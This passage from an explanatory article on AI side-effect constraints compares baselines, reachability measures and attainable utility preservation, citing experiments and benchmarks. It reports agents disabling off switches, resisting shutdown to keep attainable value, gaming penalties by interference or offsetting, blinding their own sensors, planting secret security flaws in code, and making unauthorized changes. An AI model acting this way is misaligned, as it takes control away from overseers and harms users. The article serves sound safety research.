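# Tying AI Safety Constraints to the Observed Present State or to Simulated Futures

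## What a safety constraint can be evaluated on

A safety constraint on an artificial agent is a rule that forbids or penalizes some of the agent's possible behaviour. Engineers write such rules for robots, self-driving cars and, more recently, language models that operate computers on a user's behalf. A present-state constraint is evaluated on the state the agent has just observed, or on a comparison between that state and one a step away. A simulated-future constraint is evaluated on states that a model predicts several steps ahead. Looking ahead is useful because harm often arrives well after the action that caused it, but predictions can be wrong, which is a reason to check the present state. The two kinds overlap, because most checks on the present state rely on an assumption about the future, which the designer may never have written down.

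### Agents, states and models

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem of unwanted side effects with the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. Later papers have reused the example. The vocabulary for describing such a robot comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

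The state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot, the box and the vase are, how fast each is moving, and whether the vase is intact. An observation is the data from the robot's sensors, such as a camera image. At each time step the robot takes an action, such as moving forward, and its policy is the rule that picks the action. The reward is a number that scores the step. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 when the box arrives and 0 at all other times. Amodei and colleagues expect a robot with this kind of reward to knock the vase over if that is the quickest way to move the box, because the reward depends only on the box.

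How much the robot gains by breaking the vase depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The agent maximises the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In a worked case from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If the straight route through the vase takes 15 steps and the way around takes 17, the robot breaks the vase for a gain of about 0.02. The discount factor also determines roughly how far ahead rewards matter to the agent's choices. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds, and consequences much later than that add little to the sum.

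A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An engineer may supply it as equations of motion, or the agent may learn it from data. Applying the model repeatedly, each time to its own last prediction, produces a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what a model predicts, so a constraint on a rollout is a constraint on predicted states. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

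### Hard constraints and penalties

A designer who wants to keep the vase can either forbid its destruction or charge for it. A hard constraint makes every policy that breaks the vase inadmissible, whatever reward the policy would earn. A penalty leaves all policies open and subtracts something from the reward of the bad ones. When the charge is for changing the world relative to some reference, it is an impact penalty, and Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

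r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The baseline state s′ₜ₊₁ is the reference, such as the state when someone switched the agent on or the state that would exist had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of that difference. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same form and find that it covers most proposals in the literature.

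The scaling factor β sets the size of the side-effect penalty, which the robot weighs against its task reward. Suppose breaking a vase carries a one-time penalty of 0.05. Going around the vase delays the reward and lowers its value by only 0.02, so the robot goes around. If furniture blocks the room and the detour takes 45 steps, delivery is worth 0.64 by the detour and 0.86 by the straight route. That difference of 0.22 exceeds the penalty, so the robot breaks the vase. A hard constraint would make the robot take the detour, or stay where it is if no route avoided the vase.

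Krakovna and colleagues choose the penalty because of this flexibility. Their example is an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking vases, so a constraint requiring the starting state to remain reachable would forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. They argue that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but a general rule against side effects has to cover disruptions that nobody has listed.

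Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, argue instead against using a fixed penalty coefficient for requirements that are not negotiable. The coefficient sets the trade-off between the task and the requirement, but not the level that the system has to meet. In some problems, no coefficient gives the right answer. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say one half. The correct solution is x = π/6, where sin x equals the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c · sin x. This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at an end of the interval and never at π/6. For any c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1 it is at 0, which is further inside the limit than necessary, and at c = 1 the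 two ends tie. Even where a good coefficient exists, it has to be found, which took seven training runs in their example of a network that had to have half its parameters removed.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Control engineers often soften a constraint by penalising only the amount by which the system exceeds the limit. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on machine learning in control engineering, note that in convex problems (those with a single valley) a large enough penalty of this type gives the same solution as the hard constraint, whenever one exists. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. Somebody still has to decide, before choosing the formula, whether a given vase is more like the egg or more like a safety limit.

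A third form, common in reinforcement learning, caps the expected total of violations. Its weakness, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out, is that the average can stay within the cap while individual trajectories break the condition. For example, a robot allowed an average of one broken vase per hundred deliveries can break a vase on one delivery and still comply.

### Four grades of reliance on prediction

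Penalties and hard constraints alike differ in how much forecasting they need. They fall, somewhat roughly, into four grades.

A grade 1 check uses only the observed state and needs no forecast. For example, it might check that the vase is unbroken or that the gripper is moving slower than some limit. Grade 1 also includes what *SafePred* (2026) calls reactive guardrails, which are programs that vet a language-model agent's actions without looking ahead.

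Grade 2 is a comparison with what one no-op would have produced. The robot didn't actually stand still for the last tenth of a second, so a model has to predict what the room would be like if it had, but only for that one step. The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly stopping may not be passive at all for a robot carrying a heavy box, and Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash.

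In grade 3, the forecasting is done before the agent acts. Someone computes or learns a function that assigns to each state a summary of what can still happen from there. The function may give reachability, meaning how readily the agent can still get to some other state, or a safety value, meaning the best margin from failure that any control could still maintain. For the vase, an engineer could work out, for every height and speed of fall and every position of the gripper, whether some movement of the arm can still catch it. The robot then only looks up the answer. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that verifying safety directly means reasoning over all possible trajectories, and that a safety certificate replaces this task with a condition on single states. At the moment of use, this looks just like a direct reading of the state,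 but the function already contains the forecasts and the errors of the model that produced it.

At grade 4 the simulation runs when the agent is about to act. This is usually done by a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and substitutes a fallback if the action fails. In the predictive version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, an action passes only if the filter can use its model to find a continuation that respects the constraints and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. This moves the computation from preparation to decision time. Computing a safety value on a grid takes exponentially more computation with each additional state variable. At a hundred grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. A rollout avoids the grid, but the agent has to plan again at every step.

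The main mechanisms sit on the scale as follows.

| Mechanism | Grade | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline: comparison with the state at switch-on | 1 | the observed state and a stored record |
| Stepwise inaction baseline: comparison with a no-op in place of the last action | 2 | one modelled step |
| Inaction baseline: comparison with having done nothing since the start | between 2 and 4 | a model run from the start up to the present |
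| Inaction rollout: what follows if the agent now does nothing | 4 | a model run forwards |
| Reversibility check: whether the agent could restore the earlier state | usually 3 | a reachability function |
| State-based invariant: a condition that must hold at every step | 1, or 3 if the condition marks out states from which the system can always stay safe | the observed state, plus earlier analysis for grade 3 |
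| Rollout-based safety filter | 4 | a model run for each proposed action |
| Predictive guardrail for a language-model agent | 4 | a model's forecast of the action's consequences |

These placements hold for the simplest version of each mechanism. A stepwise penalty draws on both grade 2 and grade 3 if its deviation measure counts the states that are still reachable. Not every forecast proceeds step by step. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models both on generating a continuation one action at a time and on judging a later step directly, with no intermediate states to inspect.

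### The falling vase

Suppose the robot's elbow pushes the vase off a table one metre high. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds. With steps of a tenth of a second, the vase is falling but intact in four states and broken in the fifth. The first four all satisfy the rule "the vase is unbroken". Schoellig and colleagues point out more generally that meeting a constraint at one instant does not guarantee meeting it later, because from some permitted states a violation is already unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and applies it to conversation, where, for example, an assistant should specify a microwave-safe bowl before anything has gone wrong.

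A one-step comparison does little better if its deviation measure counts only breakage. Just after the push, the vase is a few centimetres lower than it would have been after a no-op, but it is still intact, so the comparison shows no difference. Just before the vase lands, it will break whether or not the robot acts, so the comparison again shows no difference. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a vase on a conveyor belt to describe the same problem.

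The obvious fix is a stricter rule that the vase must stand on the table. Pushing the vase off the table violates this rule immediately, and checking it still requires only an observation of the present state. But whether the vase stands on the table matters only because vases in mid-air are likely to end up broken. The designer has made that forecast in advance and built it into the condition. This works for vases, which behave in well-known ways, but less well for objects and situations the designer did not think of.

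A simulated rollout can show that an elbow will knock a vase off a table before the elbow moves, provided that the model contains the vase, the elbow and the edge of the table. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that approaches a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and the delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Longer rollouts are less reliable because each prediction becomes the input to the next and small errors accumulate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that a planner which optimises against an imperfect model may select trajectories that succeed only in the model. The route that looks safest in simulation may therefore be one where the model has left out a hazard.

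Neither approach always reduces task performance more than the other. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), policies trained under a precomputed filter and under a rollout filter earned nearly identical returns on one task, but on another, those trained under the rollout filter earned much higher returns.

Even a direct reading doesn't capture the state itself, because the agent receives only observations. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could match many different places. An agent therefore has to infer its situation from the history of its observations and actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a summary of that history can be sufficient for the task but omit a variable that safety depends on. For example, a robot's memory may include the box and the destination but not the vase. Relying on observations can also give an agent an incentive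 to observe less. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, that disables its own vision so that it won't find any.

The same four difficulties arise at every grade. First, a check misses any harm that occurs after the period it covers. A robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, another example from Amodei and colleagues, has not damaged anything yet, but it may do so later. Second, models can be wrong, which affects the no-op comparison and the precomputed function as well as the rollout, since all three depend on some model of how the world changes. Third, agents may plan around the constraint. A robot that is penalized for breaking vases can gain from damage that the deviation measure scores as zero, and a better planner will find more of it. Fourth, an agent can delegate. If the robot tells a second robot to clear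 the path and then stands still, a constraint that covers only the first robot's movements gives it no penalty, even when the second robot breaks the vase.

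## Baselines for measuring an agent's impact

Krakovna and colleagues treat the two parts of an impact penalty, the baseline state and the deviation measure, as separate choices because they go wrong in different ways. A poor baseline penalizes the agent for the wrong changes, while a poor deviation measure makes the penalty too large or too small.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline compares the world now with the world when the agent was switched on. This works well in a room where only the robot moves, because the robot caused every difference. It stops working once anything else moves, because the baseline counts those changes too. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock, whose moving hands already count as a deviation.

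A penalty of this kind can also lead an agent to act against people's interests. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats it at the end. The agent's task, reaching a goal square, is unrelated to the sushi. But once the human has eaten, the world permanently differs from its starting state, so the penalty rises. The agent can avoid this by stepping into the sushi's square on its way to the goal and knocking the dish off the belt, which takes no extra steps. This is an example of interference, in which an agent prevents a change it did not cause in order to lower its own penalty.

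The inaction baseline removes the incentive by comparing the actual world with the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in both worlds, so the meal adds nothing to the difference between them. The drawback is that a model has to simulate the second world, because it never existed. Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed this comparison in 2017, imagined a world in which nobody ever turns the system on, while Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that takes a no-op at every step. Either way, longer tasks require more modelling. A model that simulated each step with 99% accuracy and made independent errors would have a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

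Even with a perfect model, the inaction baseline creates a bad incentive of its own. In another of the grids, a vase rides on the belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and should then leave it alone. But if the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so from that point on the intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline and the agent is penalized at every step. Suppose the penalty is one point per step and 15 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe leads to a total penalty of 15 points. Putting it back on the belt, where it breaks three steps later, leads to a penalty of about 3. The agent keeps its 50 points either way, so it puts the vase back. Undoing one's own earlier actions to lower the penalty is called offsetting.

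Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the actual world with the world that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalized once for the difference between a vase on the belt and a vase beside it. One step later, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so leaving it there brings no penalty that the agent could offset by putting it back. The agent also has no reason to stop the human from eating the sushi, because at each step the human would go on to eat it if the agent did nothing.

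The stepwise baseline gets this result by ignoring the agent's earlier actions. One step after the robot has pushed a vase off a table, the vase is falling in the baseline too, so the comparison misses the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore extend the comparison with inaction rollouts, and with this change the stepwise baseline became more or less the standard choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it, for much the same reasons Turner and colleagues gave.

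### Three ways to measure the difference

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that a policy takes from x to y, the maximum is over all policies, and γᵣ is a discount factor. Unreachability is what is missing from full reachability:

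d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

With γᵣ = 0.99, a chair that the robot could put back in ten steps gives R = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and a deviation of about 0.10. A vase broken beyond repair gives R = 0 and a deviation of 1. With γᵣ = 1, the time needed has no effect, so the deviation is 0 for the chair and still 1 for the vase.

However, 1 is also the maximum deviation. Whether the robot breaks one vase out of a hundred or all of them, it can never return to a room with a hundred intact vases, so the deviation is 1. Under the starting-state or the inaction baseline, a robot that has broken one vase can therefore break the other ninety-nine without further penalty. The stepwise baseline helps a little, since each new breakage is a departure from the previous state. But an action that topples the whole shelf still incurs no larger penalty than one that topples a single vase.

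Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as a remedy, looks at all states and not only at the baseline. It averages the loss in reachability over every state x in the set of states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has 2³ = 8 states if we ignore everything else. With all the vases intact, the robot can reach all eight. After one breakage it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken, so with γᵣ = 1 the deviation is 4/8 = 0.5. The deviation is 6/8 = 0.75 after two breakages and 7/8 = 0.875 after three, so the penalty now increases with each vase broken.

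For a hundred vases, the same arithmetic gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the first and just under 1 for breaking all hundred, so destroying the whole collection is penalized less than twice as much as breaking one vase. Breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. The increases shrink because the formula counts every state equally, and each breakage halves the number of states that remain reachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states far more than others.

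The third measure replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real task, and ask how well it could do on each of them. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the attainable utility measure is

d(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

where n is the number of auxiliary rewards and Vᵢ(s) is the most that the agent could collect of reward i if it pursued nothing else from state s onwards. An auxiliary reward of one point per step for every intact vase would lose a hundred times as much value from a hundred breakages as from one. Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one auxiliary reward for each state that the agent might reach.

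Somebody still has to decide which states or goals count. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna agreed that an impact measure cannot be both useful and neutral about human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill is a real loss if the water was special in some way, but nobody minds if it was ordinary, and nothing in the physics of the splash distinguishes the two cases.

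### The first tests

Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of the three baselines and the three measures on the sushi belt, the vase belt and a third grid called Box, where a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer one by pushing the box to a side where it can still be moved.

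The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every pair of state and action and updates its estimates after each step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. For every penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the scaling factor β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best final performance. They measured performance with a score, hidden from the agent, that recorded both whether it had done the task and whether it had done so safely. This tuning favors the penalties because a designer in the field has no such score, so the penalties' failures are stronger evidence than their successes.

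| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | fails Box | fails Box, and fails Vase if discounted | fails Box |
| Relative reachability | fails Sushi | fails Vase, except in one undiscounted version | passes all three |
| Attainable utility | fails Sushi | fails Vase if it counts gains as well as losses, otherwise mixed | passes all three |

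Unreachability fails Box for the same reason it fails with the vases. Once the agent has pushed the box, it is on the other side and can't restore the exact starting position, so both routes receive the maximum penalty. Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline only because the starting state of that grid is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is constant and doesn't affect behaviour. Krakovna told AXRP that this result was an artefact of the grid, and that she would have expected the measure to produce interference.

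The exception in the middle column arises when γᵣ = 1 and the penalty counts only losses. Taking the vase off the belt then incurs no penalty, because the agent could put it back, so the agent has no penalty to offset. However, the agent also incurs no penalty for any amount of reversible disorder.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty applied only to lost reachability or lost value, but not when it applied to all changes. With the starting-state baseline, none of the agents disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues had no result for the stepwise baseline because their method for computing inaction rollouts assumed a deterministic environment, which this one was not.

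None of the successful combinations relied only on observing the present state. Both the stepwise and inaction baselines used a perfect model of the environment to predict the outcomes of no-ops, and the stepwise column also used inaction rollouts. The agents estimated reachability from the moves they had seen, assuming that the same move always has the same result. The experiments therefore show which incentives each comparison creates when the counterfactual is exactly right, but not how the ranking changes when it is wrong. The paper leaves computing a baseline without a model to later work.

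### Second thoughts about offsetting

By the time of the AXRP interview, Krakovna no longer thought that the stepwise baseline was the right choice. Her counterexample is an agent that has to go shopping and opens the front door to leave the house. One step later, the baseline includes the open door, so if wind or burglars get in, that counts as something that would have happened anyway, and closing the door counts as a deviation. People want the agent to offset the effect of opening the door, because leaving it open was never part of the task. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because the door would have stayed shut if the agent had done nothing.

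On this view, the agent put the vase back on the belt because of how the task reward was designed. It had already received a one-time reward for rescuing the vase and had nothing to lose by putting it back. If the designer instead rewards every step on which the vase is intact, the agent keeps it intact, even with an inaction baseline. Krakovna conceded that the original reward was badly designed. In an early version of the grid, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect more points. She later argued that the task reward should specify what must stay true after the job, and that the impact measure should cover everything else.

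Specifying every intended consequence in the reward is difficult. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, raised the case of a system that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do all sorts of things, and the designer would have to list these consequences as intended, or the agent might have reason to cancel them. Krakovna had no good answer and described the choice of baseline as an open problem.

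Her follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, defines interference precisely. A penalty creates no incentive to interfere if doing nothing is the agent's best policy once the task reward is removed. The starting-state penalty fails this test on the sushi belt, where an agent without a task still does better by removing the dish. The paper's method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only tasks that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing. In deterministic environments, this method passes the test and is equivalent to relative reachability.

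Random events make it hard to use a simulated future as the baseline. Suppose a human has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the dish alone if the human comes and should not destroy it if nobody comes, but an average over the two futures fits neither case. The agent's effects have to be compared with the specific future that matches whether the human actually came, and outside a simulator nobody can rerun the world with the same random outcomes.

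### Attainable utility preservation

The method that Turner and colleagues built on their measure is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It works with Q-values: Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect if it took action a now and then did its best for reward i. The penalty adds up how much each Q-value differs between the action and a no-op:

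Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The agent's reward is then

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ plays the part of β and Scale(s) is the sum of the Q-values for the no-op. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary rewards, for a clean floor, for arranging flowers and for being near its charger. After a no-op, their Q-values are 10, 6 and 4, so the scale is their sum, 20. If the robot walks through a vase, the values become 8, 2 and 5. The changes of 2, 4 and 1 add up to a penalty of 7, or 0.35 after scaling. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the robot loses 0.23. With their discount factor of 0.996, a two-step detour reduces a reward of 1 by less than 0.01, so the robot goes around the vase.

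The charger counts against the robot even though its value went up. Turner and colleagues penalize gains deliberately, because an agent that escapes a shutdown has gained the ability to pursue almost any goal, and penalizing only losses would let it escape without a penalty.

*Conservative Agency* used 30 random auxiliary reward functions in each trial, each assigning every state an arbitrary number between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes to learn the Q-values, then mostly followed its own policy for another 2,000. It earned 1 for finishing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect that the grid was designed to encourage. This version of the agent avoided wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing human, putting a rescued vase back on a belt and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. It failed only on the grid with an off switch.

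Five random rewards were enough to get good behaviour in the crate grid. This supports the explanation Turner and colleagues favour, that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, so measuring the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal will detect it. If the abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, the designers would have had to draw an enormous number of rewards before one happened to resemble "leave the crate movable".

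They also tested AUP with the other baselines, and the results matched those of Krakovna and colleagues. With the starting-state baseline, AUP blocked the pallet, and with the inaction baseline it put the vase back on the belt. These variants planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The basic version had no such model and only looked up two learned numbers for each auxiliary reward. But each number is an estimate of the best future still available, so even the simplest AUP penalty belongs in grade 3.

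If λ is greater than 1, the agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so their ratio is 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.

These grids had a few dozen states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley designed the benchmark *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to be harder. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The game has billions of states, and its patterns can collapse long after someone touches them. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to environments of this size.

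Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, addressed the challenge with a single auxiliary reward. They trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random play to compress each view of the game into one number, which served as the reward. The agent spent a million steps learning the Q-values for this reward and then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty. The tasks were to build or remove patterns of cells, and the side effect was damage to unrelated green patterns. For comparison, they also trained one agent without a penalty and another that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

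| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to the agent without a penalty | AUP's reward | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, simple level | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
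| Build patterns, cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually earns no reward |

The last column shows the same pattern as the sushi belt example on a larger scale. When the agent is the only source of change, comparing against the starting state takes little computation and even beats AUP on safety, but it fails when new cells keep appearing on their own. The damage measure itself compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there had the level run without the agent. This is an inaction baseline, which only a simulator can provide.

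More auxiliary rewards had helped in the small grids, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training, though AUP also had fewer side effects than ordinary training in separate runs that used a new level for every episode. They also warned that AUP may miss effects far from the agent, since those hardly change what the agent itself can achieve.

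Later work has made more modest claims for AUP and applied it more broadly. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that collects these experiments, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that it does not reliably keep agents from seeking power. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the formula to language models. They keep the sum of absolute differences from a baseline action but replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. Instead of fixing λ, they raise it after a harmful action and lower it after a safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm approaches a target the user sets.

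In their main test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the agent was secretly instructed to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten weaker models scored the patches, and the lowest-effort patch served as the baseline. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29% of the problems and let a flaw through in 55% of cases. Always choosing the baseline solved 12% and let none through. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the method let flaws through in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of the problems, losing most of the thorough patches' advantage over the baseline. Overman and Bayati add that a method which controls an average rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

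Their baseline is whichever action the designer trusts, rather than inaction. This avoids a problem Krakovna raised on AXRP, that it isn't clear what doing nothing means in the real world, although a grid has a no-op. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's related idea of judging performance against an agent that hands every decision to a human.

Side effects are still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models changed or sent something the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

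The benchmark finds these actions without simulating a counterfactual world. It takes the log of everything the agent wrote, replays it on the starting state to check the goal, and compares each entry with a list of permitted changes. A colleague's edits never appear in the agent's log, so the sushi problem does not arise. This works because office software records who made each change, whereas there is no such record in a kitchen. It also requires designers to list the permitted changes for every task, which a general impact penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

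### Who arranged the present

Using any of these baselines means assuming that the baseline state is good, or at least a better guess at what is good than wherever the agent would otherwise take the world. According to Turner and colleagues, the starting-state baseline makes sense if the world was already in good order when the agent arrived, and the inaction baseline makes sense if processes then under way were going to put it in order. They add that the stepwise baseline makes sense if such processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. In a kitchen, the part already in order could be clean plates on the shelf, the process under way could be bread baking in the oven, and the process that adjusts could be a cook who sees that the robot has cleared the table and puts the bread there.

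*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) explains why such assumptions are often reasonable. People have been acting in the environment since long before the robot arrived, and they have already pushed it towards what they want. For example, a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact because people have been walking around it.

The observation can do more than justify a baseline. Shah and colleagues use it to infer what people want, by treating the present state as the last frame of a film whose earlier frames are missing. Let θ stand for the preferences of a person, Alice, and s₀ for the state that the robot finds. The probability of finding s₀ is a sum over all the histories that could have led there:

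p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

Their algorithm searches for the θ that makes the observed state most probable. Suppose Alice walks across a room with a vase in her path. If she doesn't care about vases, she would step on it in half of her walks, and if she does care, she never would. If the vase is intact after one walk, the evidence favours the caring Alice by 2 to 1. After ten walks, it favours her by 1,024 to 1.

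Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with relative reachability and with a simple penalty for departing from the features of the starting state. Under all three, the robot went around a vase in its path. When a toy train running on a track was added, the simple penalty made the robot break the train immediately to stop its position from changing. Under the other two methods, the robot left the train alone. In another room, the train needed a battery to keep running, which the robot's stated task did not mention. Both penalties counted using a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was gone and the train was still running, and the robot delivered the next battery.

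The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival there was not evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked through it. Both penalties protected that vase. The robot also protected the vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then led past it. Shah and colleagues mention a larger gap of the same kind. The method would not infer that people want to keep oxygen in the atmosphere, because they did not put it there.

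Krakovna and colleagues objected that this approach is tied to the starting state and should therefore lead the agent to interfere when the environment changes by itself. It did not do so in the toy train example, because the algorithm had learned that the train's position was irrelevant to Alice. That result depended on features the researchers chose by hand and on complete knowledge of how the environment works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxed these requirements by using learned models that run backwards in time from the observed state. In simulations of moving robot bodies, a handful of states from a skilled agent were enough to recover fairly good performance, but not enough to replace other information about the reward. The present state can thus carry a good deal of information about what people want, but these methods have to simulate the past, rather than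 the future, to extract it.

### The state just before acting

If the present state is such a reliable reference point, the most literal policy would be to compare the result of each action with the state just before it. This current-state baseline is a state the agent has just observed, whereas the stepwise baseline is the state that would have followed without the action.

Measuring impact against the state a moment earlier gets one kind of case right that the stepwise baseline gets wrong. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, where a no-op would crash the car and spill a cup of coffee. The stepwise baseline compares the agent's action with that no-op, so it counts no damage if the agent drives badly and spills the coffee. Comparing with the moment before does count the spill, because the coffee was still in the cup.

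The drawback is that the agent is again penalized for changes it did not cause, including the human's meal at the end of the belt. Turner's objection concerns one such change, the agent's own shutdown. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives one point for every step on which the agent is running. With a discount factor of 0.996, an agent that can keep itself running forever has an attainable value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If somebody is about to switch the agent off and it lets the shutdown happen, its attainable value falls from 250 to 0, and the current-state baseline penalizes it for the whole drop. Blocking the switch keeps the value at 250 and incurs no penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so the penalty is 0 for accepting shutdown and 250 for blocking it.

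Shutdown avoidance is therefore a form of interference in which the agent prevents a change that people want to make to the agent itself. The starting-state baseline should also encourage it, since the agent was running at the start, but the experiments disagree. The starting-state version of AUP disabled the off switch in tests by Turner and colleagues, whereas the starting-state agents tested by Krakovna and colleagues left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that disabling the switch was itself irreversible and was therefore penalized. It may also have mattered that shutdown ended the episode, so their agents received no further penalties.

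## Delayed effects and the return of simulation

The stepwise inaction baseline misses a vase dropped from a tower for the same reason it missed the one pushed off a table. One step after the drop, the vase is falling in the baseline too, so a measure that counts broken vases never penalizes the robot.

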